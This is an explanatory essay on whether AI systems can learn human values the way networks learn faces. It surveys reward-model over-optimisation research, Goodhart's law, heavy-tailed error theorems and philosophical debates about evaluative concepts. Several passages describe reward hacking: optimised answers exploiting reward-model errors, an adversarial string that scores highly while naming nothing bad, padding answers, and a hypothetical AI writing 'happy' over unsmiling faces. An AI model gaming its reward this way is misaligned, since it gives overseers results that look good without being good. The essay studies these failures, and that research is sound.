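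Gao expected the problem to be worse for planning. He argued that because an AI's model of the world is imperfect, the penalty would in practice apply to plans and rule out those too different from anything done before. Cannell thought engineers could avoid this by improving the generator and the judge together. The formula shows why both have to improve. If engineers treat the trained generator as the new original and train it again on the same score at β = 1, the result is proportional to p(x) × exp(2r(x)), as if they had trained once at β = 0.5. In the earlier example, defects would rise from one in a million to 2.2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. Correcting the score between rounds could prevent this if someone noticed the defects.

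David Johnston, another commenter, objected to Gao's comparison between a face generator and a score. Johnston suggested comparing a function that turns noise into faces people judge realistic with one that turns noise into plans people judge to have good consequences. When someone asked whether the plan generator would break under competitive pressure, Johnston replied that the face generator clearly does not, but that trying out plans raises safety concerns that trying out faces doesn't.

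Johnston's answer is right about faces as long as developers can look at the pictures and reject a generator that makes bad ones. It is less secure when a learned score replaces human judges during training, as the merged bodies and duplicated limbs in Hong and colleagues' paper show. People could still find those faults easily by looking at the pictures, but a plan with bad consequences may look fine until someone carries it out.

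## Why extremes matter for learned values

Gao told Cannell that a score has to stay accurate while something searches for whatever it rates highest. Applied to values, this becomes an argument against relying on the accuracy of learned concepts:

1. The point of giving a machine good values is that it will use them to choose between actions.
2. A more capable machine compares more actions, including many unlike its training examples.
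3. It chooses the action to which its learned values give the highest score.
4. Actions with very high scores are more likely than others to have scores that are too high.
5. So accuracy on typical cases is weak evidence about the actions the machine will choose.

The first step draws on Gao's distinction between generating typical examples and choosing the best one. The third step is disputable because a capable machine might choose differently. The fourth is close to a statistical fact, but the harm can range from trivial to total, depending on the errors in the score.

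### Choosing by a score that contains errors

Suppose each plan has a true value V and a learned score V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a plan's score is s, its expected true value is s/2, because V and X have the same distribution and must add up to s. A plan that scores 6 is therefore worth about 3 and overrated by about 3, even though the average error over all plans is zero.

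Choosing the plan with the highest score is still the best policy here. Among a million plans, the best has a true value of about 4.9, and the one with the highest score has a true value of about 3.4 on average. That average is 2.3 if the machine considers only 1,000 plans. Errors in the scores make the chosen plan worse than the best one available, but considering more plans always raises the chosen plan's average true value.

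The result changes if large errors are more common. Suppose the error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error increases. An error above 10 happens about once in 5,000 plans, compared with less than once in 10²³ under the bell curve.

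| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 in both columns, and fewer than 2% of plans score above 3. An engineer who tried the two scores on 100 random plans would have little reason to prefer one to the other. But if a machine uses the heavy-tailed score to pick the top scorer from a million plans, the true value of that plan is less than 0.1 on average.

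The outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with that of true value. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true value would again be s/2. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than true value, the two are negatively correlated among the top scores.

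### A theorem about heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the highest scores can become worthless as a guide. They assume that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost certainly huge by itself;
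- the tail of V is thinner than the tail of X by a factor that grows faster than the threshold t.

Then, as t rises, the average true value of plans that score at least t falls back to the average over all plans, so selecting for an extremely high score is no better on average than picking a plan at random.

They also examined the usual precaution, a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. This result does not require independence. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, adding 10 to the average would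 require a divergence of at least 50. When true value has a light tail, it can barely improve under such a small divergence, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This result can fail if V and X are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard bell curve and the score is exact except for plans with V between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre plans.

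Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random text with each of two open models. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores of the chatbot responses looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A chatbot that gave the best result 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This suggests that heavy-tailed error was not a serious problem in these two models, although a better search might find higher scores.

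### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim later distinguished four ways this can happen, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies them to the problem of giving machines values.

Regressional failure happens because a score is an imperfect measure of the goal, so a high score is partly luck. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone, for example, won't get the best ones. The example with bell-curve errors is also a regressional failure. Extremal failure happens when a search leaves the range in which the score and the goal are correlated. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training examples, but a search for the highest score could produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

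Tests on ordinary cases can measure regressional error, which is easy to correct. In the bell-curve example, the correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Extremal failures, such as molecular smileys, may not show up in these tests. With the heavy-tailed error above, a chooser would prefer a plan that scores 3 to one that scores 10 only if it knew how the errors behave at scores it had rarely seen.

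The other two categories are causal and adversarial. In a causal failure, the score rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, a model might learn to pad its answers. In an adversarial failure, an agent deliberately manipulates the score.

### When people's own concepts come apart

Even a perfectly accurate record of human judgements may not settle what is best. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) starts by noting that the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, although arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, the person with the strongest arms in a million would typically have a weaker grip than about six others.

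Alexander thinks happiness is similar, because it combines several correlated things, such as positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. Two people who weigh these differently will both say Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9% of such questions and never notice that their concepts differ. But if they had to design the happiest possible universe, one might turn all matter into nervous tissue that feels nothing but euphoria, which the other might find horrifying.

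A network that learned from ordinary judgements could therefore agree with both people almost perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between their two universes.

The comparison with grip strength understates the problem. The person with the strongest arms still has an exceptionally strong grip, so choosing people by arm strength also gets good results on grip. But a planner with enough options can give up one component of happiness completely to gain a little more of another. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated across the whole range, since the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If so, people with different concepts of happiness should disagree about many ordinary lives too. That would make the disagreement easier to discover, but it would not bring the outcomes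 each concept ranks highest any closer together.

### Over-optimisation of language reward models

Engineers who train chatbots often use a reward model to score their answers. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. Measuring this takes many human judgements, so researchers usually replace the human judges with a large "gold" model. They treat its ratings as correct, train a smaller reward model to predict them, and then search for answers that the smaller model rates highly.

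Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Leo Gao is the same Gao who argued with Cannell, and the paper appeared in the same month as that argument. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and their learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised answers by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

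For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and the starting score counts as zero. The number α measures how fast the answers improve at first, and β measures how fast the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a reward model whose best results came from picking one answer in 32 would have lost all the benefit at one in 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

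If the error had been purely regressional and followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute its fall mainly to extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reward models' errors depend on true value, so the features that earn an answer an undeserved high score also make it worse.

Later work found the same pattern in other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

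Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judge models with up to 14 billion parameters to train language models to write stories. They rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language models trained by verdict-only judges got higher gold ratings. The average lead was 126 points on a scale like the one used for chess players, which means winning about two thirds of the time.

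A similar reversal occurred within the training of a single judge. A version that was 79.2% accurate on the fixed stories trained a better writer than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. This is direct evidence for the fifth step of the argument, since the version that was more accurate on familiar cases was worse under optimisation.

However, the gold ratings in this experiment are not a reliable measure of quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model shared the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large model compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the story from the verdict-only training in 42 of them, which is close to chance. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the results do not show that reasoning itself was the cause.

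### The highest-scoring answers

Most searches can miss a better answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by using ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which language models build text. The reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

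The highest-scoring answers, out of more than 100,000, were mostly sensible. One model's top answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another's included "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". This slightly supports Grace's side, because a person might give these answers.

The bottom of the rankings was worse. One model unsurprisingly put slurs and words for violence and atrocities there, but another put "homosexuals" there, among fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that training examples of harmful text mention minority groups disproportionately often, and that the models learned to give those groups' names low scores.

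The researchers compared the models with 12,515 visitors to a website, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Each model scored the same items as answers to a question about which was the greatest. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, which corresponds to putting about 65% of pairs in the same order. Models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. Perfect agreement with the visitors was unlikely, because they were not a representative sample and they saw pictures as well. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

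Christian and colleagues then searched for longer answers, using one of the smaller models. The best single token scored 4.6, but the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. When they searched for answers of about 20 tokens to the question of what the worst thing ever is, they found an ungrammatical string that ended with "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5. That answer names nothing bad, so its high score is an error. There are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 256,000, and having more possible answers gives a search more chances to find such errors.

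### Whether accuracy can keep up with search

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising the learned score improved the answers at first. A defender of Grace can therefore object that over-optimisation appears only when the search is strong relative to the score's accuracy, so engineers could improve the reward model or stop searching earlier.

The evidence supports much of this objection. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, gave better results and over-optimised less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a similar finding for methods without a separate reward model: a 6.9-billion-parameter language model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. When Raychev and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one, the average gold rating of a writer's best versions rose from 1,467 to 1,630,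 even though the judge was then larger than the writer.

Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements also helps. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

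How much data a stronger search needs is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, a reward model learns from M comparisons, and K is the divergence that the search may use. The improvement in true value is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit. For best-of-n, K grows roughly as log n, so considering 1,000 times as many answers is worthwhile only with about 1,000 times as many comparisons. The reward for doing so is small. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

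Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used the reward models to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each question. The best gold score grew roughly as √log M, although log M fitted almost as well. The theory may be too pessimistic about networks, because it treats the value of each response as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses. In practice, networks generalise from the examples they learn from. But the experiments used real networks, and the growth was still slow.

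Stopping early is difficult for a different reason. These researchers could see when quality began to fall because they had a gold model. Without one, engineers have to judge the results themselves, which is harder for plans than for pictures. They also can't rely on a standard limit for the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another.

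A stronger optimiser may also reach the turning point sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model and saw little difference. But Raychev and colleagues trained writers of several sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest writers were still near their best after about 460 training steps, while the largest peaked at around step 130 and then got worse.

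*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to much more capable systems. It examines how much information about human preferences a fixed score for outcomes must contain for an agent to maximise it safely. A robot controlled by a random network would fall over and do no harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a random score would rearrange the world to raise that score. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding catastrophe with a sufficiently capable agent takes an impractically large amount of information. An agent with suitably limited capabilities produces good outcomes even from an imperfect score that would lead the more capable agent to catastrophe.

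Their result is consistent with the objection that a score can be safe for a weak search and dangerous for a strong one. The disagreement is about what happens as AI improves, because the same progress strengthens the search and improves the reward models. The experiments show that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation, but they don't measure whether that tolerance grows as fast as the ability to search.

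## Whether values can be learned as perceptual concepts are

In the experiments on over-optimisation, a gold model's ratings counted as correct by definition. Nobody has such a model of human values, so engineers who want a network to learn values have to use people's judgements and behaviour as examples, much as they use photographs to teach a network about faces. Grace's fourth premise is that values are enough like faces for this to work.

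Critics have pointed to four ways in which values may differ from perceptual concepts such as faces. People may judge outcomes less well than they judge faces. Evaluative categories may follow no pattern that a network could find. People revise their values by thinking about them, and new technology raises cases that the old examples do not cover. A difference of degree would make values harder to learn than faces, but a difference of kind would mean that part of what the network is supposed to learn does not exist yet.

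### Learning what looks good

Discussing Grace's 2022 post, Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez agreed that people can check a face generator's work almost perfectly, because a drawing that looks like a face to everybody is a drawing of a face. But a plan can look good to everybody and still be bad. In Fernandez's example, someone wants to keep a diamond safe in a room, but the diamond could be gone even though the room passes every check they know how to make.

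Erdil concluded that training would produce an AI whose results look good to people, which could be very different from good results. A GAN that generates faces avoids this problem because its second network learns what real faces look like from photographs, which show real faces whether or not anyone is good at judging them. But people have to pick out the examples of good outcomes, and if they mistake some kind of bad outcome for a good one, a network trained on those examples learns to accept it.

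This gap can appear even with faces. People easily see whether a picture shows a face, but they are poor at telling whether the face belongs to a real person. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, participants judged generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. A network that learned "real person" from those answers would also rate the generated faces as real more often.

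A network can learn a mistaken judgement very well. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, had people rate about 1,000 realistic generated faces for 34 qualities, including age, happiness and trustworthiness. At least 30 people rated each face for each quality, which gave 1,020,000 judgements. The GAN that made the faces represents each one as a list of 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂, and the researchers predicted the average rating from a weighted sum of them:

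rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂.

For most qualities, this sum explained between about half and four fifths of the variation in average ratings of faces not used to set the weights. Raters partly disagree, so no model could predict their ratings perfectly, but this one came fairly close to the best accuracy possible.

The sum for trustworthiness predicts how trustworthy a person looks. Peterson and colleagues stress that this need not match how trustworthy the person is, and that the ratings reflect stereotypes the raters share. Large eyes or upturned lips, for instance, can make a face look more trustworthy. Adding a multiple of the weights to a face's 512 numbers also makes the person in a photograph look more trustworthy without changing the person. An employer who hired treasurers by this score would select people who look honest, and a dishonest applicant could edit a photograph to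 get the job.

More raters would not solve this problem. Suppose each rating is the person's real trustworthiness plus two independent errors, one shared by all raters and one specific to each rater, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single rating is then typically off by about 1.41 (√2). The average of 30 ratings is off by about 1.02 (√(1 + 1/30)), and the average of a million is still off by about 1. Averaging over more raters reduces the individual errors, which makes the ratings more consistent and easier to predict, but it does not reduce the shared error.

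Better evidence can reduce the shared error. A bank that wants to know who is trustworthy can train a network on records of which borrowers repaid their loans instead of on impressions of their faces. By living with many outcomes, people also learn whether they are good, and they recognise many bad outcomes, such as famine, about as reliably as they recognise a face. So this difference between faces and outcomes is one of degree. It is larger for plans whose harms appear late or that nobody understands well enough to check, and people would most want an AI's help with those plans.

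### Whether evaluative categories have a pattern

Even a perfect judge might be hard to imitate if the judge's categories follow no pattern. In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky compares a poison that destroys a kidney with one that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with a hospital's help. People call only the second one fatal, because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. "True happiness" is unnatural in this sense, because whether it includes a life of electrical stimulation to the brain's pleasure centre depends largely on whether that kind of pleasure is worth having.

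The same category can be natural for one purpose and unnatural for another. Someone who only wants to hold papers together can test whether an odd object is a paperclip by using it. But if someone valued paperclips for their own sake and trained a machine on paperclips and near misses such as staples, molecule-sized paperclips would raise the same problem as molecular smileys, and no experiment on the objects could settle whether they count as paperclips. One reader of the essay added that people who use a word only to describe their surroundings can draw its boundary in different places without noticing, because every version covers the same existing things, whereas a goal also has to cover things that do not exist yet.

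This argument applies to faces as well as values, though, because the concept "face" would become just as unnatural for a machine built to fill the universe with faces. The difficulty comes from using a concept as a goal, whatever the concept is.

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell raised a doubt about evaluative words in particular, which Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context*. He argued that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that we can describe without using the word. Philosophers now call this shapelessness. Margaret Little's example is cruelty, which can consist of kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, though the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. Someone who did not share the concern behind the word might study a long list of cruel acts, described only as movements and sensations, and still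 not know how to classify the next one.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people could not learn such a word. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument:

1. People have finite minds and learn a moral word from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases share something that learners pick up on, even if nobody can put it into words.

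Games may share a set of alternatives. If some games have feature F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. The three philosophers also argued that moral words apply because of how things are. In an example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), we judge an act wrong because it broke a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change back on learning that it cost many more lives. They found it incredible that people's verdicts could follow the facts so consistently if right acts were only a random collection.

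Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality does not depend on principles, answered in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that learning from examples does not require similarities of this kind. According to Tsu, Dancy relied on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people learn most concepts from features that typical members have and others may lack. For example, people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one. This is easier to explain if they learned "bird" from typical birds than if they learned something all birds share.

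The two sides disagree less about machine learning than they seem to. Tsu points out that people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two are alike depends on how we measure similarity, and readers of Grace's 2019 post raised the same difficulty about the distance between values. But training on labelled examples can give a network a rule that accepts both minerals and rejects other stones, even if the two aren't alike in any deep way. If a network matched people's verdicts on new cases of cruelty, the rule it had learned would be a pattern in the sense Jackson, Pettit and Smith need, even if no philosopher accepted it as an account of what cruelty is.

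But this argument shows only that a pattern exists, and a learner could find a different pattern that fits the same examples. Children who learn the word "cruel" mostly settle on the same pattern as their parents, but a neural network may lack whatever makes them do so.

Väyrynen gives the best reason to doubt that shapelessness makes values special. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in other terms either, and someone who lacks the concept of pain probably cannot apply "painful" correctly. If evaluative words are shapeless, a great many ordinary words probably are too. Networks recognise horses well without a definition, so the lack of a definition is no special reason to expect them to fail to recognise cruelty.

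McDowell's outsider is also at a disadvantage because he does not share the insiders' interests and feelings. Tsu describes an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why they count as piety. A network trained on pictures of the dances would be in the foreigner's position, but one trained on human writing would have an advantage, because insiders write about why such acts matter to them. This difference between outsiders and insiders also seems to be one of degree, and it shrinks as the training data include more of people's reasons.

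### Prototypes and natural abstractions

The philosopher Paul Churchland compared moral knowledge with face recognition in the 1990s, long before Grace did. He described a small network that had learned to recognise faces, and proposed that people acquire moral knowledge in much the same way. Experience with examples divides a network's internal space into regions, each organised around a prototype, such as a typical face or a typical betrayal. On this account, people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about which prototype the situation fits rather than which rule to follow.

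If Churchland is right, Grace's fourth premise is close to literally true. But a learner that uses prototypes will be least reliable far from typical cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a similar view of people, in which moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in entirely new circumstances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* goes further, suggesting that an experienced moral judge may not need prototypes. On this view, someone understands cruelty if they know the many ways it can affect what a person should do. The entry compares this with knowing the word "and", which joins two claims in some sentences but does something else in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers understand these uses without comparing them to a central one. The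 comparison is encouraging for machine learning because language models have also learned from examples to handle "and" correctly in all these uses.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarised with a little information, and that many kinds of learner will discover the same summaries because they are the useful ones. For example, a box of gas contains trillions of molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that affects distant objects. If the hypothesis is right, networks and people might form the same concepts even without the same examples. People care about things like trees and friends, which may be natural abstractions, and seldom about the positions of particles. If so, a network that modelled the world well would already have the concepts in which people's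 values are framed.

This would support Grace's argument in a way that accuracy on familiar cases does not. If networks and people share a concept because of how the world works, rather than because of which photographs someone collected, their agreement should extend further beyond the training data.

The evidence so far is mixed. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and found that the theorems did not yet support the hypothesis's main claims and that there had been few experiments. Adversarial examples and metamers show that image classifiers share some patterns that people do not notice, and that each network also has peculiarities of its own.

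In Yudkowsky's poison example, "kidney" and "brain" could both be natural abstractions, and a network might learn them perfectly. But the line between a dangerous poison and a fatal one depends on how much people care about each organ, which the network would have to learn from people. A small mistake about how much they care would be a case of misweighting, which often does little damage but can do a lot when an activity's benefits and harms nearly cancel.

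### Verdicts that nobody has reached yet

People don't always choose what they value. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they know the rule. A learner that assumed they chose what they preferred would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Similarly, a drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but a record of the addict's purchases would show only the first desire.

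These examples are easy to correct, because an observer can see what the child is trying to get and can ask the addict. But many writers on AI define a person's real values as what that person would endorse after learning all the relevant facts and thinking for a long time. Nobody has finished doing this. In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky describes moral argument as a way of drawing and redrawing the boundaries of our values, which changes the values as well as clarifying them. If so, today's moral judgments are examples of a concept that people are still working out.

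People can correctly say whether a photograph contains a face, so engineers can set some labeled photographs aside to test a trained network. They cannot test a network's accuracy about values this way in cases where people have not yet given the answer that matters, which is the one they would give at the end of reflection. This is a difference in kind that neither more data nor a larger network would remove.

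A network could still learn something about reflection, because people leave records of changing their minds. Courts overturn earlier rulings, and writers explain why they gave up a belief. From enough of these records, a network might learn which considerations tend to persuade people, and engineers could test it on changes of mind it had not seen. It would then have to extrapolate from single changes of mind to the end of a long process of reflection. A learner that predicted each step with 99% accuracy would get 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time, if its errors were independent. Later arguments might correct some of those errors or build on them.

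How much this matters depends on how precise the target is. Grace regards human values as a range. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong similarly says in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. A range is easier to hit than a single point, but engineers would have trouble telling whether they had hit it without examples of the values people would hold at the end of reflection.

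### Extending a value to a new case

Reflection can change people's verdicts on old cases, and new technology creates cases on which they have no verdict. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner controlled all the air above the land. The invention of aeroplanes made this a problem. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that choice, because otherwise anyone who flew across the country would face countless lawsuits for trespass. The new rule did landowners very little harm and made air travel possible.

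A learner that knew only past verdicts on trespass could not have worked this out, but one that also understood why people care about owning land might have. The aeroplane case raised no new moral considerations, unlike the Schiavo case in Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories". People already valued privacy and travel, and only had to weigh them in a new combination. So data about more of human life would help a network with some new cases, but not with those that depend on a moral judgement nobody has made.

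Armstrong has tried to turn this kind of extension into a method. In AXRP's interview, model splintering means that the concepts used to define a goal break down because the AI's picture of the world has changed. Concept extrapolation means carrying the goal over to the new picture. Armstrong sees a continuum of cases, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new theory that may do away with the things the goal was about.

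The concept of energy changed with the theory of relativity but had a clear successor. The everyday idea of temperature has two successors, because physicists now define temperature in terms of energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study what it is to feel hot or cold. A machine told to keep people warm would have to decide which of the two its instructions referred to.

Armstrong's main demonstration uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A network trained to pick out the happy pictures could rely on either the face or the word. If an AI rewarded for producing happy pictures gained the ability to change the words, it could write "happy" across an unsmiling face. Under Armstrong's proposal, the AI should detect that the expression and the word no longer match, and list the goals that are consistent with its original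 examples.

In a simpler task, each training image shows a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve of either digit would be enough to sort the images, so the list of possible features could be very long. Armstrong's solution is to look at new, unlabeled images. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but if they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between the halves.

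Once the AI has a list of candidate goals, people can help it choose. If there are 200 candidates and each question rules out half of them, eight questions are enough, because 2⁸ is 256. In the case of the smiling faces, the AI only needs to ask whether an unsmiling person with the word "happy" across the picture is happy. Asking people would also deal with Hibbard's molecular smileys, as long as the AI asked before making any. But the method works only if the right goal is on the list and people know the answer. It would not have settled whether Terri Schiavo was still a person, because people could not agree on that.

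Armstrong is hopeful that the right goal will often be easy to find. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to produce more such videos, which would be a disaster. But the happiness of the people in the videos should also rank high among the candidate goals, because it explains the data far better than stock prices or the orbits of Jupiter's moons do. If the AI can rule out making videos as the goal, it may be left with roughly what its designers wanted. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and says it is unproven.

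Human history is also encouraging in places. Armstrong points out that the American founders wrote that all men are created equal without intending to let women vote, yet later generations extended the principle to women by fairly direct steps. Most people now think this extension was right, but many at the time did not. An AI trained on the founders' verdicts could have agreed with them perfectly and still opposed votes for women.

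Extending values to new cases therefore involves both differences of degree and differences of kind. If people would answer confidently on hearing a new case described, values differ from faces only in degree, and a network can learn the answer by generalising well or by asking. But there is no answer yet for the network to match if people would first have to argue about the case, perhaps for generations.

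### How much harder values are to learn

Kaj Sotala, who had worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at a position between Yudkowsky's and Grace's after a debate with Richard Loosemore. Loosemore had criticised a thought experiment in which an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala explains in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that an AI that misread its instructions so badly would have failed much earlier. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. It would need to understand a great deal about what people mean to carry out even ordinary requests.

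Sotala agreed, and also gave up an earlier belief that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so difficult that the best efforts would probably fail. That belief rested on human values being both complex and fragile. Complexity had come to seem less of an obstacle, because networks trained on fairly simple language tasks were picking up much of the structure of the world as a side effect. This left a "weak difficulty thesis", that human values are harder to learn correctly and internalise than most other concepts, and that an otherwise intelligent AI might therefore act against them.

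The weak thesis fits the four differences well. Values are harder to learn because judges can be fooled and because the categories depend on what people care about, but both problems also affect other concepts to some extent. A more fundamental problem is that people haven't finished reflecting on their values, but this leaves most everyday verdicts unchanged. Someone who expects people to change their minds about some moral questions can still be confident that torture is wrong.

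The main argument for the weak thesis is that values may have many degrees of freedom. An AI could learn values that look human in every test and then, once it became much more intelligent, extend them in ways that most people would reject. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more optimistic about AI up to human-level intelligence. He thinks that if people teach a system their values consistently and thoroughly, in real situations, while its intelligence grows to that level, it will very probably end up acting on those values. His claim is compatible with the main argument, which concerns what happens beyond human-level intelligence.

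Grace observes that people also learn many of their values from examples, which supports Goertzel. Children see a tiny fraction of the situations they will face as adults, yet most grow up with recognisably human values. But a child also starts with a human brain, which may supply information that the examples lack. Sotala once spoke to someone with very little emotional empathy who had believed, until a rather late age, that people cry when hurt as a deliberate strategy to get sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, despite this mistake, and realised the truth only when a romantic partner cried in the person's arms.

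The story can support either side. The person in it learned from the same kind of examples as everyone else and predicted ordinary behaviour well, yet was wrong about something as basic as whether other people's pain was real. But further evidence corrected the mistake, and the person later developed a sophisticated understanding of other people by reasoning about them. A network that lacks human feelings might do the same if its training included the right evidence. However, engineers may take some of what the brain supplies so much for granted that they never think to check whether a network lacks it.

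People's bodies may also keep their values similar as those values change. A reader of Goertzel's post suggested that human concern for animals grows slowly partly because people eat meat. An AI that began with human values but never ate might develop this concern much faster and come to regard a cow's life as equal to a person's. People would disagree about whether the AI had failed to learn human values or had reached the right conclusion before humans did.

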